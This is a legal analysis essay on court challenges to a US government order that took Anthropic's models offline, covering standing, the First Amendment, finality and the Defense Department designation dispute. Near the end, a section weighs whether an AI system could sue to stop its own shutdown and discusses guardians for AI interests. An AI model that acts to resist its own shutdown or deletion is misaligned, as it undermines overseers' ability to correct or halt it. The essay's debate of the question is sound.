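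The government might also argue that Anthropic had lost nothing the Fifth Amendment protects. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could reply that it already had contracts with paying customers, many of them American, and that the order had in practice forced it to stop serving all of them.

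Even if Anthropic had won on due process, it might not have got its models back. In Hesai's case and two earlier ones about terrorist designations, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors but left the designations in force while the government corrected the errors. A due process claim is therefore most useful for getting access to the government's evidence. If that evidence is weak, the claim can help to overturn the order, but the government may reissue it after a proper hearing.

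### Is a model protected speech?

A challenger could also argue, without relying on the APA, that a shutdown restricts speech in violation of the First Amendment. The challenger must first show that some part of the model is speech, and courts might treat the parts differently.

Source code has the clearest First Amendment protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the amendment covers it because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for model weights is weaker, since nobody can read billions of numbers as a message, and a judge might consider them part of a machine. A developer could answer that its weights embody its choices about what the model should say, much as a newspaper's layout reflects its editors' choices.

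A model's answers look most like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. That right may be a more promising basis for challenging a shutdown, because it does not require a judge to decide whether a machine can speak. It would help American users but not foreigners abroad, who have no First Amendment rights.

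If a model is speech, an order that requires a licence before anyone can use it resembles a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court and prove its case. Any restraint before the court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to rule promptly. Lutnick's order had none of these safeguards, since it applied until further notice and left it to Anthropic to apply for a licence.

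A Ninth Circuit panel used this reasoning against export controls in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a case brought by a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. The panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never issued a final ruling on the point.

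The government has a strong reply in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to licensing unrelated to what a speaker says. Commerce could argue that it was concerned with Fable 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws, not the opinions the model expressed.

The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests how a court would review a shutdown order that affects speech. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must pursue an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It upheld the law because Congress was trying to stop China from collecting data on 170 million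 American users.

A court would easily accept preventing cyberattacks as an important aim. It would find it harder to decide whether the government could have achieved that aim without cutting off every foreigner. Anthropic could argue that a new classifier was enough, since Lutnick withdrew the order once the company had one. Commerce could reply that the classifier did not exist on 12 June. The TikTok case is also an imperfect guide, because Congress studied the danger before passing a law against a foreign-controlled company, whereas Lutnick acted against an American company within hours of a warning.

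### How far judges defer

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes. Judges still defer to an agency's findings of fact and to policy choices that Congress left to it. If the government orders a model offline under a statute that covers "unacceptable" cyber risks, the judge decides what kind of risk the statute covers but will usually accept a reasoned official estimate of how dangerous the model is.

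*Loper Bright* would help less in a challenge to the June order, because the Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections that ECRA excludes. In an ultra vires claim, the judge asks only whether the official's reading was plainly wrong, so the government can win even if the challenger's reading is better.

A court's deference to the government on facts does not extend to constitutional questions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to the government's view that even peaceful help could strengthen terrorist groups, but did not defer to its reading of the First Amendment. A judge can therefore accept that a model is dangerous and still find that an official acted for an unconstitutional reason.

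Deference matters even more when a challenger asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks an order while the case continues. The test is close to the one for a stay, and a court normally denies the injunction if the challenger is unlikely to win. In the 3D-printing case, the Ninth Circuit found that the challengers were unlikely to win and did not consider the other factors. A challenger who is likely to win must also show likely irreparable harm, and the judge must weigh that harm against the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training because the public interest in a well-trained fleet outweighed possible harm to whales. The government would make a similar argument about a model that it considered a cyber threat.

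### Anthropic's fight with the Defense Department

The dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

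Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth made formal designations on 3 March under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive defence systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first designation in federal district court in San Francisco and the second directly in the D.C. Circuit.

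#### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could have defeated the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The speech in question was the company's public argument about how the military should use AI, so Anthropic did not need to show that Claude was speech.

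Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought that this email and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply the same model were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also noted that the government later discussed using Mythos.

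Lin's due process ruling shows how a hearing might have prevented a mistake. Michael had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it had no access to a model once the department deployed it, and that the department tested each new version before use. The government abandoned the claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future update. If the department had shown Anthropic the memorandum beforehand, the company could have corrected the error. According to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit, the company did not receive the formal determination in that case until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

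Lin also found that Hegseth had misread section 3252, because the statute is about covert sabotage and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found that he had not seriously done so. The department's regulations required the Under Secretary for Intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company.

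Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim against Trump's order to the agencies. Although Lin thought the order was unlawful retaliation, she held that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

The government asked the judge to send the designation back to the department without setting it aside. She refused because Hegseth had made serious substantive and procedural errors, and because the government had not shown that her preliminary injunction had caused any harm in five months. She set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. The department could still lawfully choose another AI supplier.

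#### The ruling in Washington

In the case under section 4713, however, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to stay the designation. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they gave more weight to the danger of interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

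A short shutdown order may end before a court rules on it. Lin granted her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to reject the company's emergency motion. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, so even if Anthropic had sued immediately in June, a court working at either pace would have ruled about when he withdrew it, or later. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but would have had little time to examine technical evidence about a jailbreak.

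The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of section 4713 by training it not to perform certain tasks. It did not matter whether Anthropic had a bad motive, because Congress was concerned with what a supplier does to a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

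The majority also accepted much weaker evidence of risk than Lin had. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude after deployment. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports, the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited Claude's refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved these, and rejected the company's free-speech and due process claims.

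Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her concern applies to every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

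The two courts could reach different results under the statutes without contradicting each other, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not. Their views on the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit thought the department could reasonably worry that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute made it unreliable in military operations. Lin's account better explains why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business, which had nothing to do with the reliability of military systems. The D.C. Circuit's account is more plausible as an explanation for the narrower step of removing Claude from those systems.

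On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government had appealed in April against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other, so contractors still have to keep its products out of the defence work the second one covers.

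### Why the export order would be harder to review

Lin could apply the full APA, so the government had to file the record of its decision, and she could compare its stated reasons with the evidence it had at the time. She noticed, for example, that Michael had written his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. A challenger to the June order would have no APA claim to use to demand such a record. It could request documents to support a constitutional claim, but it would first need enough evidence to keep the court from dismissing that claim.

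Section 3252 also contains a narrow definition and a list of required steps, and Lin could test the decision against both. ECRA gives Commerce much more discretion, because it lets the department restrict exports for broad reasons of national security and foreign policy. A precise statute gives a challenger specific requirements to argue the government violated, though the challenge can still fail, as Anthropic's did in Washington.

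Hegseth and Trump made a retaliation claim much easier by explaining their motives on social media. Lutnick's letter contained no insults and no explanation. The June order came less than three months after Lin's injunction against another part of the same administration, but that timing would be weak evidence of retaliation because Amazon's report gave Commerce a separate reason to act. The report also made the claim of urgency more credible than it was in March, when the Defense Department had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

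If the government wants to shut down another model, it may be able to choose which statute to use. An order under IEEPA would be subject to full APA review and to the protection for informational materials. An order under ECRA would avoid both, which gives officials a reason to describe a shutdown as an export control even when they also want to stop Americans from using the model.

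## Who is entitled to bring a challenge?

A court with the power to review a shutdown order will do so only for a challenger with standing. Anthropic almost certainly had standing to challenge the June order, but it negotiated instead. Its customer Legion LegalTech sued, and probably had standing too, although some of its staff lost access because of a choice Anthropic made. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order, so no court ruled on whether it was entitled to sue. Someone who wanted the models to stay offline would have had a much weaker claim to standing.

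### The federal test

The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court gave its standard account of what this requires in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). An environmental group had challenged the government's decision that federal agencies did not have to consult wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. One of its members had travelled to Egypt to see the habitat of the Nile crocodile, and another had been to Sri Lanka, home to endangered elephants and leopards. Both hoped to return "some day", but the Court held that this was not enough because neither had actual plans to go.

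Under *Lujan*, a challenger must show an injury that is concrete, affects the challenger personally, and has either happened or is imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant, not to the independent choice of someone outside the case. A favourable ruling must also be likely to remedy the injury (redressability). The challenger has to meet this test for each claim and each remedy.

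The Court added that there is usually little doubt about standing when the government acts against the challenger directly, but that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the government regulates someone else. Most people who lose access to a model are in the second situation, because the government sends its order to the developer.

A person who sues under a statute must usually also have an interest that the statute arguably protects or regulates. This is called the zone-of-interests test. In 1991, for example, the Supreme Court held that postal workers could not challenge a decision to let private couriers carry some international mail, because Congress had created the postal monopoly to protect the mail service rather than postal jobs.

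Courts apply the zone-of-interests test generously in cases under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but it is less clear how the test applies to an ultra vires claim under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which excludes most of the APA. Either way, an American business could point to ECRA's statement of policy, under which the government should use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy.

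### The developer and its employees

There would have been little doubt about Anthropic's standing to challenge the June letter. Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic and threatened it with penalties, and the company lost sales by complying. Anthropic had claimed a similar injury in its March lawsuit over the Defense Department's designation. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic alleged in its complaint that the government was already cancelling contracts and that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term.

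A company can sue over an export rule without first breaking it and waiting for a fine. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, FedEx challenged rules that it said forced it to police the contents of its customers' parcels. FedEx lost, and in 2022 the appeals court rejected its ultra vires claim on the merits. Since federal courts must be satisfied about standing before they reach the merits, the case suggests that a developer could also sue before breaking a rule.

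The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. An engineer on a work visa who could no longer use the model she was hired to improve would have a good argument that the order injured her, especially if she lost pay or a promotion. Lutnick's letter of 26 June would have removed that injury for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Her American colleagues would find it harder to sue. If their only complaint was that the company had lost value, a court would probably leave that claim for the company to bring.

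### Legion LegalTech

Legion claimed an injury separate from Anthropic's. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, Legion described Fable 5 as "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and alleged that each day of the shutdown left its engineers without work and disrupted its product. Lost working time is a concrete injury even without the contractual right that Legion also claimed, so a court would probably have accepted this part of the case.

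Legion's case was strongest for its Canadian developers. The order forbade Anthropic to serve them without a licence, even from Canada, so their loss followed directly from its terms. Commerce could have replied that Anthropic was free to apply for a licence, but Legion could not make it apply, and even a successful application would have taken time.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone "rather than attempting to segment access by nationality". The government could therefore have argued that these employees lost access because of a choice by Anthropic, which was not a defendant.

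Two Supreme Court cases show how a judge might have approached this argument. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged a wildlife agency's opinion about endangered fish. The opinion did not bind the agency that ran the reservoirs, but that agency risked penalties for ignoring it, and following it meant less water for the ranchers. The Court found causation because an injury can be traceable to the government if its action has a "determinative or coercive effect" on what someone else does.

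In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The US Supreme Court held that the challengers lacked standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had often moderated similar content for their own reasons, and the challengers could not show that government pressure had caused the particular restrictions they complained about, or that stopping the officials would change what the platforms did.

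Legion's case looks much more like *Bennett*. Anthropic sold both models until Lutnick's letter arrived, and said that night that it was disabling them for all customers "to ensure compliance". It had about 90 minutes, no reliable way to check nationality and the threat of criminal penalties if it got someone's nationality wrong. There is no sign that it had another reason to cut off Legion, a law-software company in San Jose.

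This argument would have weakened over time, however. A 90-minute deadline explains why Anthropic switched off everyone on 12 June, but Legion did not sue until 23 June, and a judge might have asked why Anthropic still had no system for letting Americans back in. Anthropic could have answered that checking the nationality of so many users was expensive and intrusive, and that a single mistake might be a crime. The Next Web found both models still offline the day after Legion sued, so Thubron is probably wrong to report, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks. If that report is right, Legion's American staff would have had access again and its claim would have rested on the Canadians alone.

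Legion also had to show that winning would help. The court could have stopped Commerce from enforcing the order, but it could not have told Anthropic to switch Fable 5 back on, because Anthropic was not a party. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the federal approval of California rules that made carmakers sell more electric cars. The Supreme Court held that they had standing because removing the rules would probably lead to more sales of petrol cars, and so of fuel. It rejected the argument that carmakers would go on building electric cars anyway because customers wanted them.

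Anthropic's response was at least as easy to predict. It had publicly disagreed with the order and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Fable 5 returned the day after Lutnick withdrew the order, but a judge assesses standing as of the date of the lawsuit, so Legion would have had to rely mainly on the earlier statements. The government's best reply would have been that Anthropic was negotiating with Lutnick and might have kept Fable 5 offline until officials were satisfied, even if a court had allowed it to restore access. This might have delayed the benefit to Legion, but probably would not have made it speculative.

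Even a successful claim might have helped only Legion. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. It left open whether a court can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the APA, but ECRA excludes that part of the APA. A judge might therefore have told Commerce to stop enforcing the order only against Legion's access. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted only named organisations, shows that this was workable. Anthropic would still have had to agree to switch Fable 5 on for one small customer.

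Legion also sued because its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to other developers, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A challenger with a real injury can sue for any reason, so that worry would not have hurt Legion's case, but it would not have been enough by itself. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

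Other business customers could have sued on similar grounds, and some may have had a further injury. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach a restricted model, including through internal tools that pass requests to it. The cost of these controls would count as an injury, but Commerce could answer that its letter bound only Anthropic, so other companies had nothing to comply with.

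### Individual users and foreign nationals

An American who paid for Fable 5 and could not use it lost money, and losing even a few dollars is enough for standing. Someone who used it without paying has a more doubtful claim. In environmental cases, courts have accepted the loss of a place to walk or swim as an injury, and a judge might treat the loss of a free chatbot the same way. Either user would face the argument that Anthropic, not the government, had cut off Americans.

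American users could also claim a right to receive speech. In *Murthy*, the Court refused to let people sue merely because the government had restricted speech they might have wanted to hear, and required a concrete connection to a particular speaker. A regular user of Fable 5 has a connection to the model, but would still have to persuade the judge that its answers are somebody's speech.

Anthropic's choice does not complicate a challenge by foreign users, because the order explicitly covered them. A French student at a university in Boston could show injury and causation more easily than her American classmates. She could also rely on the Constitution, which protects foreigners living in the United States, though not always to the same extent as citizens.

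A customer in Toronto could show the same injury but would have fewer arguments. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so the customer would have to argue that Lutnick exceeded the powers Congress gave him. Foreigners can bring such a claim in a US court. Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese company, sued the Commerce Department in its *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021), and the D.C. Circuit considered its statutory argument before rejecting it.

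A Hong Kong electronics company did better in *3NOD Digital (Hong Kong) Limited v. United States Department of State* (Law360, 2025). In March 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the office that had refused to take the company off a sanctions blacklist lacked the authority to make that decision, and sent the company's request back for review. In both cases, the government had blacklisted the company by name. A customer in Toronto is one of a vast number of people affected by an order to someone else, so the customer's claim is more difficult but probably not impossible.

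### States

A state cannot sue the federal government just to protect its citizens from a federal policy; it needs an injury of its own. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), Missouri could challenge a plan to cancel student debt because a loan company the state had created would have lost about $44 million a year in fees. A state could make a comparable argument if researchers at one of its public universities had built their work on Fable 5. The argument would be easier to make if some of those researchers were foreign.

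States may also want tighter controls, as in the dispute over files for 3D-printed guns. The most helpful precedent for them is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastline to rising seas, and the Court gave it "special solicitude", meaning it judged the state's standing more leniently. But Congress had expressly allowed such challenges in the Clean Air Act, and it has not done so in ECRA. The Court has also been less generous to states since then. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to demand that the government arrest more immigrants, even though the states said they bore some of the costs.

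### People who want a halt kept or imposed

Suppose a nonprofit believes that Fable 5 will help criminals attack hospitals, and wants a court to reverse Lutnick's decision to let the model return. The nonprofit can sue on behalf of its members only if at least one of them would have standing. It cannot create an injury for itself by spending money on the problem. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), when it turned away doctors and medical groups that opposed making an abortion drug easier to prescribe but did not prescribe or use it themselves.

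The nonprofit would have to base its standing on the risk of harm to its members. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit allowed an environmental group to challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, because the evidence implied that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a group has standing because some unidentified member will probably suffer harm, so a group has to name a member who would be harmed.

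A risk can qualify even if everybody shares it. Massachusetts could sue over its own coast even though rising seas threaten millions of people. It is harder to show that harm from a dangerous model is imminent and who will suffer it. No one has an estimate of the risk from Fable 5 like the one the environmental group had for skin cancer. If a group fears that a future model will kill everyone, the injury to each member would be terrible, but judges would probably consider it too speculative.

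A hospital would be better placed to bring a challenge if it ran old software with a known flaw, and tests showed that Fable 5 could exploit that flaw when weaker models could not. Because the harm would still depend on a criminal choosing to attack, the hospital would need evidence that such an attack was likely and that taking the model offline would substantially reduce the danger.

A challenger with standing would still face the rule in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. In that case, prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injections because it had never approved them for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court reasoned that an agency has limited money and staff, and is better placed than a judge to decide which violations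 to pursue. It also noted that an agency that does nothing is not using its coercive power against anyone, and that an enforcement action, unlike a refusal, gives a court something definite to examine.

The presumption does not hold if the statute specifies when the agency must act. The Court also left open the possibility of review when an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, or adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. These exceptions would probably help little with a frontier model under present law. Under the emerging-technology provision Lutnick cited, the Commerce Secretary "shall" establish controls, but only on technology the government has already identified under that provision, and he decides which controls are "appropriate".

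People can sometimes avoid *Heckler* by asking an agency to make a general rule instead of enforcing an existing one, since courts review refusals to make rules, though very deferentially. But the right to request a rule comes from section 553 of the APA, which ECRA also excludes. A challenge to Lutnick's letter of 30 June would have had one advantage, because lifting the controls was a definite step. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision on 3D-printed guns, however, the APA would not have been available for that challenge either.

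Opponents of a model can take part in a case without starting one. If a developer challenges a shutdown order, a nonprofit can ask to join on the government's side, although it would need its own standing to appeal if the government chose not to. It can also give the court its views as an outsider without having standing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google did this in support of Anthropic in March. An outsider can influence the judge's reasoning but cannot ask for a remedy or appeal.

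### Could an AI system sue to stop its own shutdown?

No US court appears to have decided whether an AI system can challenge its own shutdown. Lawyers argued the question in a mock trial at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco in September 2003. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, represented BINA48, a fictional computer that had learned that the company that owned it planned to disconnect it. She asked for an injunction against the company. A jury drawn from the audience sided overwhelmingly with the computer, but the lawyer playing the judge set the verdict aside because he thought the legislature should decide the question.

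Federal judges have taken a similar position on animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to challenge the Navy's use of a powerful sonar. The Ninth Circuit said that nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from letting animals sue, since corporations, ships and legally incompetent people can be parties to a case. But Congress had not done so in any of the statutes the lawyer relied on, including the APA, which allows a "person" to sue and defines the term to cover individuals, companies and other organisations. A suit in the name of an AI system would presumably fail for the same reason.

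The same court returned to the question in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia, had apparently taken pictures of himself with a photographer's unattended camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued the photographer for infringing the monkey's copyright. Bound by *Cetacean Community*, the court reluctantly accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing, but it dismissed the case because the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue.

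PETA claimed to act as Naruto's "next friend", someone who brings a case for a person unable to do so, such as a child. A next friend ordinarily needs a significant relationship with that person and must be truly dedicated to their interests. PETA had not shown that it was closer to Naruto than to any other animal. The majority also thought that only Congress could allow someone to be an animal's next friend, and worried that an organisation might use an animal's name to pursue its own goals.

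An AI system would have the same difficulty finding a representative. Its developer has the closest relationship with it but may be the one shutting it down. Devoted users would want the model back for their own sake. Unlike a macaque, a model can say that it does not want to be shut down. But a developer can train it to say the opposite, and a user can often get either answer by changing the prompt, so a judge could not safely treat what it says as evidence of what would be good for it.

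Supporters of extending standing can point out that corporations can sue, so the law does not require a party to be conscious. The legal scholar Christopher Stone argued in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) that guardians should be able to sue on behalf of natural objects. A similar guardian for AI systems could raise a loss that nobody else would have a reason to raise. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing in June, and Legion sued over its own business. If a future system has interests of its own, a lawsuit filed after its developer has deleted the weights would come too late.

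The comparison with corporations has limits. A company's lawsuit serves people, such as its owners and creditors, and the law specifies who can instruct its lawyers. With an AI system, it is unclear whether the plaintiff would be the weights, one running copy or a single conversation, and a developer could start thousands of copies in an afternoon. Allowing an AI system to sue could also be unsafe. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, a stay of the shutdown would keep it running while the court considered its rights.

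Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Without granting personhood, Congress could let a public guardian challenge the deletion of a model's weights, but not the decision to switch the model off. The guardian could not keep a harmful model running, but the model could be restored if people later concluded that it had interests worth protecting. The case for even this limited step depends on whether AI systems can have such interests, which remains unresolved.

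## When has a decision been made that a court can review?

Even a challenger with standing has to wait until there is a decision to challenge. A court would probably have treated Lutnick's letter of 12 June as a decision as soon as Anthropic received it, even though the company could still apply for a licence. A court probably would not have reviewed the earlier phone calls unless a challenger could show that officials were using threats to suppress speech. The withdrawal on 30 June would not necessarily have ended a lawsuit already under way, but it made a new one much harder to bring.

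### The test for a final decision

The Supreme Court set out the APA's two-part test for final agency action in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a case about Oregon ranchers and endangered fish. The action must complete the agency's decision-making and cannot be tentative or a step towards a later decision. It must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. The wildlife agency's opinion in that case met the test because the agency running the reservoirs could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions.

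The Court has since applied the test in a practical way. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency decided that an Idaho couple had filled in protected wetlands on their building plot, and ordered them to restore the land. They faced penalties of up to $75,000 a day. The agency argued that its order was not final because it had invited the couple to discuss any mistakes in the order. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an agency's willingness to reconsider a decision does not make it provisional.

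In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps formally determined that land where companies wanted to dig peat in Minnesota contained protected waters. The Corps had not ordered the companies to do anything and could revise its view if new information emerged, but the Court still held that the determination was final. A finding in the companies' favour would have protected them from government enforcement for five years. Instead, they risked severe penalties if they dug without a permit.

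Whether a court can review a decision also depends on who made it. In *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit refused to review a letter in which Federal Trade Commission staff told telemarketers that a technology they used was illegal. The commissioners had not adopted the letter and were free to disagree with it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not sue over a government tester's statement that a model's safeguards were weak. By contrast, Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic himself.

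In Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to Hegseth's post on X forbidding military contractors to do business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer told her that the post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. She held that the ban was final anyway because Hegseth ran the department, demanded immediate compliance, and could enforce the ban by quietly refusing contracts to companies that ignored it. The government also argued that he could not have meant what he wrote because he lacked the power to order it. Lin rejected this argument because it would let officials escape review by exceeding their authority.

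Hegseth had also used the post to direct his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin called it "a close call" whether that instruction was final by itself, since the formal designation followed four days later. She did not need to decide the question. She held that the Treasury, the State Department and six other civilian agencies took final action when they cut ties with Anthropic on Trump's orders. But she found too little evidence that five others had finished deciding. One of them, the Department of Veterans Affairs, had suspended access to Claude only "until further guidance is received".

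Lutnick's order also sounded temporary, because it applied "until further notice". But unlike Veterans Affairs, which was waiting for instructions from someone else, Lutnick had already imposed a requirement and threatened to punish Anthropic for breaking it.

### A press release that counted as a rule

The Commerce Department lost a similar argument about form in May 2026. A year earlier, it had announced in a press release that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and model weights. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send new rules to Congress, which can vote to disapprove them.

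Commerce replied that the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) agreed about the planned repeal, because the department had not yet taken the steps to carry it out. But Commerce had also instructed its staff to stop enforcing the existing regulation, and that instruction affected exporters without any further process. GAO therefore held that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule, even though the existing regulation had not been repealed.

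The decision would be of limited use to a company challenging a shutdown. GAO said that court precedents about when a private party can sue do not govern the Congressional Review Act, and the Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied with it. The Act also excludes rules aimed at one named entity, an exclusion that would probably cover Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. If Commerce used a press release to impose the same licence requirement on every developer, it would probably have to send that rule to Congress, because ECRA's exemption from the APA does not extend to the Congressional Review Act.

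### When the APA does not apply

The finality requirement comes from the APA, so ECRA's exclusion of APA review removes it too. A challenger bringing a constitutional or ultra vires claim does not have to satisfy *Bennett*. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), for example, a labour board put professional and non-professional employees in the same bargaining unit without the vote the statute required. The board's decision was not a "final order" that the employees could appeal under the labour statute, but the Supreme Court let them sue because the board had broken an express prohibition.

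The dispute must still be ripe. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug companies challenged a rule about the names on their labels before anyone had enforced it. The Supreme Court allowed the case because the question was purely legal and the companies faced an immediate choice between paying to change their labels and risking prosecution. Anthropic was in a similar position on 12 June. A court could have decided, without more facts, whether ECRA covers access to a model, and Anthropic had to stop serving customers or risk criminal charges.

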